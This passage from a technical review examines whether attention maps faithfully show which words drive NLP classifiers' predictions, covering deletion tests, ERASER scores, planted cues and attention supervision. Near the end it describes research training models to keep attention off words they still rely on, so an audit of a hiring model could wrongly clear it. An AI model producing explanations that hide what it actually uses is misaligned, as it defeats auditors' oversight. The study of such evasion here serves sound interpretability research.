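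The last row comes from Wiegreffe and Pinter's fourth check, in which they trained a complete network to match the original's predictions while using different attention. This addresses their own objection, because one set of parameters has to work for every text. On full movie reviews, one such network had an F1 score of 0.906, compared with 0.902 for the original. Its attention differed from the original's by an average of 0.405, on a scale where identical maps score 0 and maps with no words in common score 0.69. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that such networks exist but are harder to find than Jain and Wallace's results suggested, and that researchers should hesitate to treat attention as the one faithful account of a prediction.

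Jain and Wallace acknowledged in the revised version of their paper that the trained attention layer might be unlikely to produce their alternative weights. They also agreed that a prediction can have several plausible explanations, but argued that the model should then highlight all of them.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. The reply defends attention as a partial and often useful sign of which words are informative. Neither paper gives any reason to think that a high overlap score shows the marked words produced the prediction.

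### The debate in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still cite both sides. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) calls the question contested and notes that the classic experiments mostly covered encoder models for classification. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) repeats the point that different attention maps can produce the same output. *Order in the Court* (2021) reports that some researchers asked why anyone should worry about the faithfulness of attention when there are other ways to measure a word's importance.

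Researchers increasingly expect claims about attention to be tested by intervention. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes the field as having moved from reading attention patterns directly to recognising that causal tests are necessary. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) still presents attention as an explanation of its legal classifier, but supports this by removing the most-attended sentences and checking how the predictions change.

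Results from large language models also suggest caution. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied why models sometimes use a word after being told not to. In the hardest cases, the attention weights were almost the same whether the model failed or succeeded. Average attention to the forbidden word was 0.011 in failures and 0.012 in successes, and attention to "Do not" was 0.006 in both.

### Deleting the marked words

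The most direct test deletes the marked words and measures how far the probability of the predicted label falls. Deleting almost any words can lower it, so the researcher also needs to delete the same number of unmarked words with the same parts of speech and similar frequency. If $M$ is the set of marked words, $C$ a matched set and $p(\cdot)$ the probability of the label that the model predicted for the full text, the effect specific to the marked words is

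$$[p(x) - p(x \setminus M)] - [p(x) - p(x \setminus C)] = p(x \setminus C) - p(x \setminus M)$$

For example, suppose a model gives "The long room had wooden chairs, cold soup and bland bread" a 0.95 probability of being negative. The probability falls to 0.50 without the marked words, "cold" and "bland", and to 0.90 without "long" and "wooden". Deleting the marked words therefore lowers the probability by 0.40 more than deleting the other two adjectives. If a text has several matched sets, the researcher can average over them, then average the effect over the test set.

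A separate run should delete the most-attended words, again with a matched control. This tests whether attention falls on words the prediction depends on, while the first deletion tests whether the prediction depends on the marked words. In the film review, neither deletion would change the prediction, which would show that the high overlap score was misleading.

When a model is very confident, a large effect can look small as a change in probability. A fall from 0.999 to 0.98 lowers the log-odds, the natural logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, by about 3. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) reports both scales for this type of test.

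In *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, Patil (2025) used a separate, simple linear classifier to mark the words that most supported a news topic, much as a lexicon marks emotional words. With those words deleted, DeepSeek-R1, a large language model, classified the articles with 84.75% accuracy, compared with 85.37% when random words were deleted. If the test covered all 7,458 articles in the study, the difference is about 46 articles. Deleting the marked words therefore lowered accuracy only slightly more than deleting random ones, perhaps because the rest of the article also reveals its topic. Deleting words that pointed to a different topic raised accuracy to 87.68%.

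### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung and colleagues turned deletion into two standard scores in their ERASER benchmark. If $r$ is the set of words being tested and $m(\cdot)_j$ is the probability of the label $j$ that the model predicted for the full text, then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

Comprehensiveness measures how much the predicted probability falls when the marked words are deleted, so a high value means the model relied on them. Sufficiency measures how much it falls when *only* those words are kept, so a low value means they were enough for the prediction. In the example above, comprehensiveness is 0.95 − 0.50, or 0.45. If the predicted probability is 0.88 with "cold bland" alone, sufficiency is 0.95 − 0.88, or 0.07.

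The set $r$ can be the marked words or the top words from an attention map. For attention, DeYoung and colleagues averaged the scores from using the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. In a 16-word sentence, 1% and 5% are less than one word, so a researcher with short texts should use whole numbers of words.

Computing the two scores together gives more information than either one alone. For the marked words, the usual interpretations are:

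| Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | The marked words carry most of the evidence |
| Low | Low | The marked words are enough, but other words supply the same evidence |
| High | High | The model needs the marked words and their context together |
| Low | High | The model relies mainly on other words |

If a model gives an empty text a 0.90 probability of being negative, almost any small set of words from a negative review will seem sufficient for that prediction, because the model predicts negative by default. The researcher should therefore report the prediction for an empty text, or for a few random words, next to the sufficiency score.

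ERASER's results show that one method can agree better with people while another better identifies the words that affect the prediction. The next table compares attention with LIME, which deletes many random subsets of words and fits a simple model to the changes in the prediction. Agreement is the area under the precision-recall curve against human highlights.

| Dataset | Agreement, attention | Agreement, LIME | Comprehensiveness, attention | Comprehensiveness, LIME | Comprehensiveness, random words |
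|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 0.417 | 0.280 | 0.129 | 0.187 | 0.058 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.244 | 0.208 | 0.036 | 0.213 | 0.029 |
| Common-sense questions | 0.606 | 0.544 | 0.080 | 0.223 | 0.072 |
| Fact checking | 0.235 | 0.291 | 0.037 | 0.212 | 0.034 |
| Sentence pairs | 0.395 | 0.513 | 0.105 | 0.437 | 0.081 |

On the top three datasets, attention matched people's choices of words better than LIME did, but deleting attention's top words affected the prediction less than deleting LIME's. Except on movie reviews, deleting attention's top words had little more effect than deleting random words. On sentence pairs, attention had a worse sufficiency score than random words, 0.583 against 0.487. LIME has an advantage in this comparison because it chooses words by testing the effect of deletions, but that doesn't explain why attention scores so close to random words.

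These results still influence practice. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), a study of language models with some attention layers removed, uses the two ERASER scores and cites the benchmark as a reason to prefer LIME and a similar method over attention.

### When the scores disagree

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Suppose a model gives "Dreadful, not good" a 0.95 probability of being negative.

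| Word tested | Probability without it | Comprehensiveness | Probability of the word alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dreadful | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 |
| not | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.35 |

"Not" has the better comprehensiveness because deleting it leaves "Dreadful, good". "Dreadful" has the better sufficiency because it is clearly negative by itself.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such reversals are possible between any two of comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a third score called infidelity. Infidelity applies to explanations that give each word a number, and measures how badly those numbers predict the change in output when the input changes. Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness is an incompletely specified requirement, so researchers have to justify their choice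 of score by the claim the explanation is meant to support. Comprehensiveness is the right score for testing whether a model *needs* the emotional words, and sufficiency is the right score for testing whether those words are enough.

Two explanations being compared should also contain the same number of words, because deleting more words usually changes the prediction more, and keeping more usually preserves more of it. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) examined a test in which a word's score sets its chance of staying in the text. Random scores kept 80 tokens on average, while several gradient-based methods kept only about 18 to 21, so the comparison partly measured how much text was left. Comparing a lexicon that marks 40% of the words with one that marks 5% would have the same problem.

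### What sufficiency says about human highlights

Researchers often interpret a low sufficiency score as a sign that people highlighted informative words. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* tested this in 2025 with four transformers of similar size and six datasets, covering tasks such as sentiment, hate speech and argument detection. If the interpretation were right, such words should be easier for models to identify, and training that directs models' attention to them should help more.

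Neither expectation held reliably. Sufficiency was unrelated to how well models learned to identify the highlighted words. Training attention on the highlights improved average performance in only 6 to 8 of 14 task versions, depending on the model, and sufficiency didn't dependably predict which ones. BERT's sufficiency scores were positive across the tasks, meaning it did better with the full text, while ModernBERT, a newer model of the same kind, had negative scores overall.

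The most surprising result was that the models more often classified an individual text correctly when its sufficiency score was high, meaning that the highlighted words alone were *not* enough. For BERT trained with highlights, on the task where that training helped most, accuracy was 62 percentage points higher in the tenth of texts with the highest scores than in the tenth with the lowest. The corresponding gap for ModernBERT was 1 point. The researchers concluded that sufficiency measures the effect of the surrounding words more than the value of the highlighted ones, and proposed calling it "contextual impact".

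The way the score is calculated may explain part of this pattern. The study illustrates it with the probability of the *correct* label, whereas DeYoung and colleagues use that of the predicted label. If the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.95, the sufficiency score can range from −0.05 to 0.95. If it gives the correct label 0.30, and so gets a two-class text wrong, the score can range from −0.70 to 0.30. Very high scores are therefore possible only for texts the model gets right, and very low ones only for texts it gets wrong, whatever people highlighted. Using the predicted label avoids this problem, though sufficiency still depends on the context as well as the highlighted words.

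### Unnatural texts and redundant evidence

The usual objection to deletion is that it creates texts unlike anything in the training data. Deleting "cold" and "bland" may leave "The soup was and", and the prediction may then change because of the broken grammar rather than the missing words. Keeping only the marked words is worse because it leaves a bare list.

Replacing the words with a neutral placeholder instead of deleting them keeps the text's length and the other words' positions, but it can change the scores. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, the comprehensiveness of one method on sentence pairs fell from 0.664 with deletion to 0.598 with a mask placeholder, and its sufficiency worsened from 0.260 to 0.383. The better methods beat random words either way. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, however, found similar sufficiency scores with deletion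 and masking.

Bastings and colleagues found that LIME usually worked better on BERT with the placeholder for unknown words than with the mask placeholder. They suggest this is because the unknown-word placeholder appears when BERT is trained on the task, but the mask does not. A researcher should therefore prefer a placeholder that appeared in the classifier's training on the task, and report results for at least two kinds of replacement.

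The matched control helps with this objection because deleting "long" and "wooden" also breaks the grammar. But it accounts only for the damage that both deletions cause, and deleting "not" damages a sentence in a way that deleting few control words would.

Redundant evidence causes the opposite error. If either "cold" or "bland" is enough for a negative prediction, deleting one of them has no effect, and a researcher might conclude that the model uses neither. Deleting all the marked words together avoids this error when they include all the redundant evidence, but not when unmarked words are also enough, as "sent it back" may be in "The soup was cold and bland, so we sent it back". A small effect therefore shows only that the model can make nearly the same prediction without the marked words, not that it didn't use them. Low sufficiency together with low comprehensiveness suggests that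 the evidence was redundant.

Retraining the model on texts without the marked words also doesn't show whether the original model used them. The new model's inputs would resemble its training data, but it might learn to use other evidence. Its accuracy would show only whether the marked words contain information that the rest of the text lacks.

### Counterfactual edits

A counterfactual edit avoids much of the trouble with deletion because it changes a few words and leaves a natural sentence. A researcher might change "bland" to "tasty" in one copy of a review and "soup" to "salad" in another. A model that uses the marked word, "bland", should change its prediction for the first copy but not the second. The researcher can also easily check whether the model relies on the rating by changing "3 out of 10" to "8 out of 10" and leaving every opinion word unchanged.

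Edits are especially useful for names, which Anoop and colleagues counted as decisive. Replacing "Lillard" with the name of an unknown player shows whether the model responds to that person or to any name in that position. If the prediction stays the same across many such swaps, attention to the name is weak evidence that the model has learned how readers feel about Lillard.

The result of each edit depends on the replacement word, since the edit tests only one alternative. Changing "bland" to "mild" may leave the prediction unchanged even if the model relies on "bland", because both words suggest weak flavour. Testing several replacements for each word gives a more dependable answer. The researcher should also have someone read a sample of the edited sentences, since careless swaps can produce sentences as odd as those left by deletion.

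### Planting words that the model must use

In ordinary texts nobody knows exactly which words a model uses, so every test above relies on some assumption. Bastings and colleagues avoid this by planting cues. Their procedure works as follows:

1. Choose a cue made of words that don't occur in the data, such as two invented words whose order determines the label.
2. Insert the cue at random positions in copies of real texts, relabel those copies to match the cue, and add them to the training data. Bastings and colleagues made each dataset 20% larger this way.
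3. Train one model on the mixed data and another on the original data.
4. Check that the model trained on mixed data gets close to 100% on new texts with the cue, while the other model does no better than chance.
5. Check whether the explanation method ranks the planted words at the top.

The check in step 4 establishes whether the marked words drive the model's prediction. In the experiments, the models trained on mixed data averaged more than 99.9% accuracy on texts with the planted words, while the other models got 50%, so the planted words must have driven the predictions of the models trained on mixed data.

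The tests covered gradient-based methods and LIME, but not attention. Results depended heavily on the model and the cue. For BERT, one simple gradient method had a precision of at least 0.99 in seven of nine tests, meaning that nearly all the words it ranked highest were planted. For a bidirectional recurrent network, the same method's precision was only about 0.5 whenever the cue had two words.

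In the 2019 debate, Jain and Wallace used a gradient measure close to another method in the study, which multiplies the gradient by the word's vector. In the recurrent network, that method always found single-word cues, but its precision on two-word cues ranged from 0.35 to 0.92. Attention's poor agreement with gradients is therefore weaker evidence against attention than if gradients were always right.

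*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) tested attention in the kind of bidirectional network that many overlap studies use. The researchers gave 12,000 beer reviews random labels, then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. Only the articles could reveal the label. The network was over 97% accurate, so it must have used them. Yet the articles, which made up 7.9% of the words, received 8.6% of the attention, only 1.09 times what they would get if attention were spread evenly.

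A further experiment made the articles informative in one half of each review and uninformative in the other. One network put its attention only on the informative articles, so its heat map would have looked very convincing. The pattern didn't persist when the researchers trained the network ten more times, although accuracy stayed above 97%. They recommend a "dry run" of any explanation method on a model known to use certain words before applying the method to the model of interest.

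For an overlap test, the dry run can use the same attention layer and AUC code, with the planted words as the reference map. An AUC near 0.5 would mean that attention in this type of network can miss words that the prediction depends on entirely. Planting a decoy would also help, such as "wonderful" inserted equally often in positive and negative texts that contain no other opinion words. The decoy doesn't help predict the label, so high attention to it would show that attention can agree with a lexicon even when the marked words don't affect the prediction.

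Passing a dry run is weaker evidence than failing one because a planted cue completely determines the label, while real reviews contain many partial and redundant clues. Attention that falls on a planted cue may not fall on those clues, so the researcher still has to delete or edit the marked words in real texts.

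## Scoring models that were built or trained to attend to the marked words

Researchers sometimes design a classifier so that its attention falls on emotional words, or on words people have highlighted, and then cite its overlap score as evidence that it uses those words. Suppose a developer adds 1.5 to the attention score of every lexicon word before the softmax. In "The soup was cold and bland", this raises the score of "cold" from 1 to 2.5, above the score of 2 for "soup". The AUC against the same lexicon rises from 0.88 to 1, and the marked words' share of the attention from 0.69 to 0.91. The developer could have predicted this improvement without running the model, so it doesn't show what the model learned from the reviews.

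In published models the marked words usually enter less visibly, through extra input features, through the word vectors or through the training objective.

### Lexicon features in the attention layer

Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2018), in *Leveraging Multi-grained Sentiment Lexicon Information for Neural Sequence Models*, gave the attention layer of a sentiment classifier direct access to a word list. Their attention score for the $t$-th word is

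$$e_t = v^\top \tanh(W_1 h_t + W_2 s_t + b)$$

where $h_t$ is the hidden state and $s_t$ is a learned vector if the word is on the list, or all zeros if it isn't. The list has 2,759 positive and 5,111 negative words, partly from Hu and Liu, plus 35 negation words such as "not" and 62 intensifiers such as "very". The attention layer can therefore tell listed words from unlisted ones whatever the hidden states contain.

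Nothing forces the network to give more attention to the listed words, and it hardly did. Zeng and colleagues admit that the attention weights mostly differed only slightly, and that common words tended to get more. Accuracy on movie-review sentences was 79.3% without the list, 80.2% with the list in the attention layer, and 82.8% when the word vectors also included the type of each listed word. A similar network with ordinary attention had reached 81.0% in another study.

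This model had Hu and Liu's list, so a high overlap score against that list would mean little. A low score would still show that the network spread its attention over other words.

### Word vectors reshaped by an emotion lexicon

A lexicon can also enter through the word vectors, where a reader of the attention formula won't see it. Ordinary vectors such as GloVe come from the contexts in which words occur. "Good" and "bad" occur in similar contexts, so their vectors are often close together. Seyeditabari, Tabari and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Embeddings*, adjusted existing vectors to separate such words by minimising

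$$\sum_{(w,e)\in S} d(v'_w, v'_e) \;+\; \sum_{(w,\bar e)\in O} \max\big(0,\, 1 - d(v'_w, v'_{\bar e})\big) \;+\; \sum_i \sum_{j \in N(i)} \big|d(v'_i, v'_j) - d(v_i, v_j)\big|$$

Here $v$ and $v'$ are the old and new vectors, and $d$ is one minus their cosine similarity. $S$ pairs each word with an emotion the lexicon assigns to it, and $O$ pairs it with the opposite emotion. The first term pulls "abduction" toward "sadness", and the second pushes it away from "joy". The third term holds each word at roughly its old distance from its near neighbours $N(i)$, so that the vectors keep their other information.

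With GloVe, the average similarity between words for the same kind of emotion rose from 0.38 to 0.49, and the similarity between joy words and sadness words fell from 0.23 to 0.11. The test words came from a different psychological model of emotions. But many of them, such as "grief" and "rage", are probably also in the lexicon used to adjust the vectors, so the test partly measured the adjustment itself.

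### Affect-enriched vectors and the published overlap scores

In *REDAffectiveLM*, Anoop and colleagues used this method to make new vectors, called emoGloVe, and fed them to the same kind of bidirectional network as in their 2022 study. They compared this network with one that used ordinary GloVe vectors. The table gives both networks' overlap scores, with the GloVe network first in each pair.

| Lexicon and dataset | AUC | Cosine | Hit rate |
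|---|---|---|---|
| DepecheMood++, REN-20k | 0.8829 → 0.9537 | 0.8296 → 0.9603 | 0.9043 → 0.9438 |
| DepecheMood++, RENh-4k | 0.7096 → 0.8182 | 0.6851 → 0.8636 | 0.7648 → 0.8071 |
| DepecheMood++, SemEval-2007 | 0.8092 → 0.9001 | 0.8203 → 0.8821 | 0.8981 → 0.8999 |
| EmoWordNet, REN-20k | 0.8497 → 0.9098 | 0.8010 → 0.8490 | 0.8901 → 0.9413 |
| EmoWordNet, RENh-4k | 0.6988 → 0.8104 | 0.6606 → 0.8128 | 0.7205 → 0.7551 |
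| EmoWordNet, SemEval-2007 | 0.8040 → 0.8896 | 0.7919 → 0.8090 | 0.8624 → 0.8873 |

All 18 scores rose. Accuracy at picking the readers' top emotion also rose, from 63.62% to 65.09% on REN-20k, from 50.50% to 51.98% on RENh-4k and from 52.60% to 56.20% on SemEval. The gain on REN-20k is about 60 more correct answers on some 4,100 test texts. The gains on RENh-4k and SemEval are about 12 of 800 and 9 of 250, which could easily be due to chance.

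Anoop and colleagues concluded that the enriched vectors help the network find the key terms and give them weight. Their examples fit this conclusion. In the headline about the Greek police, the enriched network highlighted "attackers", which the ordinary one had missed, and the predicted share for anger rose from 0.19 to 0.47, much closer to the readers' 0.55. But the new vectors change the hidden states as well as the attention weights, so the better prediction may have nothing to do with the attention weights. Training both networks with uniform attention would help separate the effects. If the enriched vectors still raised accuracy by as much, the gain wouldn't depend on where the attention fell.

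The vectors and the marked words come from different lexicons. The vectors come from the NRC Emotion Lexicon, in which people linked over 14,000 words to eight emotions. Both lexicons used to mark words for scoring derive from readers' votes on Rappler.

Although the two word lists have separate origins, DepecheMood++ is so large that it almost certainly marks most of the words whose vectors were changed using the NRC lexicon. It also marks many others, so it is hard to know how much the words with changed vectors account for the higher scores. Switching to the more selective NRC Affect Intensity Lexicon would make the circularity worse, because many of its words came from the lexicon used to change the vectors.

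The REN-20k comparison is also doubtful because the ordinary network's six overlap scores are identical to those published for REN-10k, as they are in Kadan's thesis. Its accuracy differs (63.62% against 60.55%), so the network was evidently retrained, or at least tested, on the new data. The two REN-20k rows may therefore compare the ordinary network's overlap on REN-10k texts with the new network's overlap on REN-20k texts. The rows for RENh-4k and SemEval don't have this problem, because both studies used those datasets.

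All the scores also come from the masked map, which gives uniform attention a perfect score, so flatter attention could have caused the rise. The gains are inconsistent with the metrics' definitions, under which AUC should rise half as much as the hit rate. On SemEval with DepecheMood++, the hit rate rose by 0.002 but AUC rose by 0.09.

The attention maps come from only one part of the system that Anoop and colleagues propose, the recurrent network. The full system combines this network with XLNet, a large transformer, and reaches 76.68% on REN-20k, compared with 67.26% for XLNet alone. XLNet supplies 1,024 of the 1,224 numbers that represent each text, so even a perfect overlap score for the recurrent network would leave most of that representation unexamined.

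### Adding agreement to the training objective

The most direct route is to reward agreement during training. The usual objective has the form

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{att}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}$ penalises wrong labels, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{att}}$ penalises unwanted attention maps, and $\lambda$ sets how much the second penalty counts.

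In their study of plausible attention, Nguyen and colleagues tried three versions of the attention loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{att}}$ in recurrent networks, using 50-word Yelp reviews, hate speech and sentence pairs.

The sparsity version needs no reference map. It penalises the entropy of the attention weights,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{att}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i \log_n \alpha_i$$

which is 1 when attention is uniform and 0 when it all falls on one word. The human version rewards overlap with the words people highlighted. If $r_i$ is 1 for a highlighted word and 0 otherwise, and $\beta_i$ is the word's attention score squeezed into the range 0 to 1, the overlap is

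$$J = \frac{\sum_i \beta_i r_i}{\sum_i \beta_i + \sum_i r_i - \sum_i \beta_i r_i}$$

The paper gives $J$ as the loss, but minimising it would teach the network to avoid the highlighted words, so the code presumably minimises $1-J$. Nguyen and colleagues used $\beta_i$ because supervising the softmax weights directly didn't work. The third version pulls attention toward an automatic map of nouns, verbs and adjectives. For reviews and hate speech, the map weights each word by how often annotators highlighted it, so this version still depends on human highlights.

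Sparsity and human supervision raised agreement with people on all three datasets. The automatic map helped on reviews and sentence pairs but did little for hate speech, where the same word can be hateful or harmless depending on context. Too much sparsity hurt performance on sentence pairs. With $\lambda = 0.06$, attention in one example shrank to "with" in the first sentence and "rug" in the second, and the overall F1 score dropped from 0.815 to about 0.793. Human supervision also reduced performance on sentence pairs, which Nguyen and colleagues attribute to annotation instructions that led people to skip words both sentences shared.

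On the reviews, supervision from the automatic map even beat human supervision. Models trained on the automatic map agreed with people as well as the map itself did, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.65 for reviews and 0.52 for hate speech, since a model that learns to copy a map also copies its mistakes. With every method, plausible maps were harder to get from networks with three or five recurrent layers than from networks with one.

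### Agreement that barely affects the predictions

Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, supervised a single attention head in BERT. Their loss is the mean squared difference between that head's attention from the classification token and the ones and zeros of the human map. Attention weights sum to one, so when people highlighted several words, the loss can't reach zero and is lowest when those words share all the attention equally. They applied this loss only to hateful and offensive posts.

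The table shows how the results on English posts changed with $\lambda$. The passage score is the lenient ERASER score, which counts mostly overlapping passages as matches. The fairness score is an AUC for telling toxic posts from normal ones among posts that mention identity groups.

| $\lambda$ | F1 for the labels | Correlation of attention with highlights | Passage score | Token F1 | Fairness score |
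|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.671 | −0.084 | 0.019 | 0.122 | 0.717 |
| 0.05 | 0.670 | 0.475 | 0.397 | 0.540 | 0.714 |
| 10 | 0.683 | 0.624 | 0.537 | 0.648 | 0.712 |
| 100 | 0.694 | 0.649 | 0.572 | 0.678 | 0.716 |

Even the weakest supervision turned a head that ignored the highlighted words into one that mostly attended to them, yet classification and fairness hardly changed. Eilertsen and colleagues see this as a benefit, since the explanations improve with almost no loss in either. But it is also a reason for caution, because we would expect the predictions to change more if the highlighted words had become much more important to them.

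The choice of head made almost no difference either. Each of the 12 heads in layer 8 reached a passage score between 0.53 and 0.55 after supervision, and averaging the heads in any layer from 6 to 11 worked about as well. Eilertsen and colleagues call this robustness, but when the loss supervises a single head, BERT's other 143 heads can still carry information about any other word to the final layer.

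The supervised model had a much higher passage score than the published result for BERT without supervision (0.539 against 0.130). Its area under the precision-recall curve was slightly lower (0.753 against 0.778), so it selected words better at a fixed cut-off but did not rank them better overall. Faithfulness was mixed, with worse comprehensiveness (0.417 against 0.447) and better sufficiency (−0.013 against 0.057). These gaps may partly reflect differences between the studies, so a cleaner test would compare the supervised model with the same model at $\lambda = 0$.

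A model's attention can suggest a different label from the one it predicts. For example, in a friendly post containing a reclaimed slur, the supervised head put 99% of its attention on the slur, but the model correctly classified the post as normal. Something else in the text must have affected how the model treated the slur, and the heat map doesn't show what it was.

### Looking at the same model with other methods

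If supervision makes a model rely on the marked words, other measures of word importance should also reflect the change. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, tested this with a transformer trained on movie-review sentences, averaging results over 15 seeds. They used AUC to measure how well each importance method's scores matched the marked words. Two of these methods, ALTI and DecompX, trace each word's contribution through all the layers.

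| Training | F1 for the labels | Top-layer attention | Rollout | Gradient times word vector | ALTI | DecompX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No supervision | 0.930 | 0.356 | 0.279 | 0.507 | 0.590 | 0.585 |
| Top-layer attention supervised | 0.936 | 0.786 | 0.279 | 0.506 | 0.645 | 0.584 |
| Top-layer attention supervised strictly | 0.934 | 0.876 | 0.282 | 0.515 | 0.683 | 0.576 |
| Rollout supervised strictly | 0.908 | 0.632 | 0.891 | 0.676 | 0.879 | 0.769 |

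Supervising the top layer raised its AUC from 0.356 to 0.786. ALTI's score rose a little, and the scores of the other three methods hardly changed. When the researchers checked each layer separately, only the top one had become more plausible. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the model "hides" its use of other words in the lower layers, where the loss isn't applied. That is, changing the top layer's attention is the easiest way to reduce the loss, and it leaves the earlier processing almost unchanged.

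The strict versions in the last row force the attention loss close to its minimum instead of trading it off against classification. With rollout, which combines all the layers, the weight on the marked words then rose under every method, so the model probably relied on them more. But it classified worse, both on these sentences and on four other sets of reviews.

Weaker supervision of the top layer did improve the average F1 score on those other sets, for instance from 0.910 to 0.931 on full movie reviews. The other importance methods give little support for crediting this gain to better evidence, although agreement rose at the same time. None of these methods is a perfect guide to what a model uses, but an increase in agreement that appears almost only in the quantity the training rewarded is weak evidence that the model changed which words it relies on.

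Training can also push attention away from the marked words. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) trained models to keep attention off chosen words while still using those words for their predictions. The model itself produces these weights, unlike the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace searched for after training. A low overlap score therefore doesn't rule out reliance on the marked words. For example, someone auditing a hiring model could find almost no attention on gendered words and wrongly clear it.

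### The case for aiming at plausibility

Some researchers reply that agreement with people is the right goal anyway. Mihaila makes this argument for ExpNet, a small network that learns to predict which words people would highlight. For each token, ExpNet takes 24 numbers from the last layer of a fixed BERT model: the attention to and from the classification token in each of 12 heads. It passes these numbers through 16 hidden units to produce a score between 0 and 1.

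Mihaila trained ExpNet on two tasks at a time and tested it on the third.

| Token F1 | ExpNet | Best other explanation method | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment in movie reviews | 0.398 | 0.350 | 0.258 |
| Hate speech | 0.473 | 0.396 | 0.293 |
| Grammatical errors | 0.468 | 0.356 | 0.387 |

On grammar, random selection beat every method except ExpNet, so it is the fairer comparison there. ExpNet's 95% interval, 0.389 to 0.547, lies barely above random selection's score. ExpNet could also select as many words as passed its threshold, while the other methods had to select a fixed number, 15 on the grammar task. On AUC, which needs no threshold, some gradient-based methods scored slightly higher than ExpNet on grammar and hate speech.

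Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model, marked words in the training sentences for the sentiment and grammar tasks, while people marked the test sentences. When ExpNet was tested on hate speech, it had therefore been trained only on a language model's predictions of what people would highlight.

Mihaila gives three reasons for preferring plausibility to tests of faithfulness. Deleting words creates unnatural texts, a network can compensate for a deleted word through redundant paths, and nobody has the true explanation to compare with. Plausibility also matters directly in high-stakes settings, where people have to understand the explanation.

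These difficulties are real, but they don't make agreement a measure of what the model used. ExpNet shows this clearly, because training it doesn't change BERT. BERT makes the same predictions by the same computation, whatever F1 score ExpNet reaches. If two groups of people highlighted different words, two versions of ExpNet trained on their highlights would explain the same prediction differently. Mihaila reports no test of faithfulness and recommends reading ExpNet's output as "explanations aligned with annotator reasoning patterns" rather than as ground truth. Planting words that a model must use answers part of the third objection.

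On that reading, the method may still help a moderator with hundreds of posts to review by showing the words another person would highlight, even if the classifier used different ones. A researcher could test how much ExpNet depends on the classifier by training it on attention from a copy of BERT that had never learned the task. If ExpNet scored just as well, its highlights would reflect general patterns in language rather than the classifier's decisions.

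People tend to prefer explanations from supervised attention. Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019), in *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, showed workers 166 correctly classified movie reviews, each with three sentences highlighted by a network with supervised attention and three by a network without it. Workers judged that the supervised network's sentences better supported the label in 43% of reviews and the other network's in 20%, and rated the two equal in the rest.

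On reviews that both networks got wrong, Strout and colleagues noticed that the supervised network tended to highlight sentences supporting the wrong label, while the other network more often highlighted sentences supporting the right one. They had too few cases to be sure. Either network's highlights could be faithful, depending on what it used to make its prediction. But a reader who sees well-chosen support for a wrong label has less reason to question it, so a method that improves explanations of correct predictions may make errors harder to catch.

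### Scoring on held-out words and repeating the deletion test

Before scoring a model like these, a researcher should find out which words it was built or trained to attend to, and how. Emotion lexicons share many words, so testing with a differently named lexicon isn't enough. The researcher has to count the overlap between the two word lists on the texts being tested.

The cleanest remedy is to split the lexicon at random, build the model with one half and score it on the other. Forms of the same word, such as "disappoint" and "disappointed", should go in the same half. Repeating this with the halves swapped shows whether the result depends on the split. A higher score on the held-out half means the model has learned to attend to emotional words in general, not just the ones it was given.

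Words from the first half should then be left out of the scoring, because counting them as unmarked penalises the model for attending to words that everyone agrees are decisive. In the soup review, if "bland" helped to build the model and "cold" is held out, counting "bland" as unmarked means that "cold" outranks only three of five unmarked words, which gives an AUC of 0.60. With "bland" left out, "cold" outranks three of four, and the AUC is 0.75.

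Scoring against human highlights avoids using the same word list for training and scoring, but a model trained on highlights has to be scored on new ones. Testing it on new texts marked by the same annotators under the same instructions shows whether it has learned to imitate them. Highlights from other people, on another kind of text, are a harder test. Ferreira and colleagues annotated Yelp reviews for this purpose and found that supervised attention improved there too, though by less than on movie-review sentences.

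Held-out agreement still measures only where attention falls, so the researcher should also repeat the deletion test on the model with and without the intervention, deleting the same marked words from the same texts and using the same matched controls. If AUC rises from 0.70 to 0.90 while the extra effect of deleting the marked words goes from 0.31 to 0.32, the training has moved the attention but left the model's reliance on those words almost unchanged. A rise in the extra effect from 0.31 to 0.45 would be evidence that the model relies more on those words, provided the rise appears across several training runs and also in log-odds, since one model may be more confident than the other.
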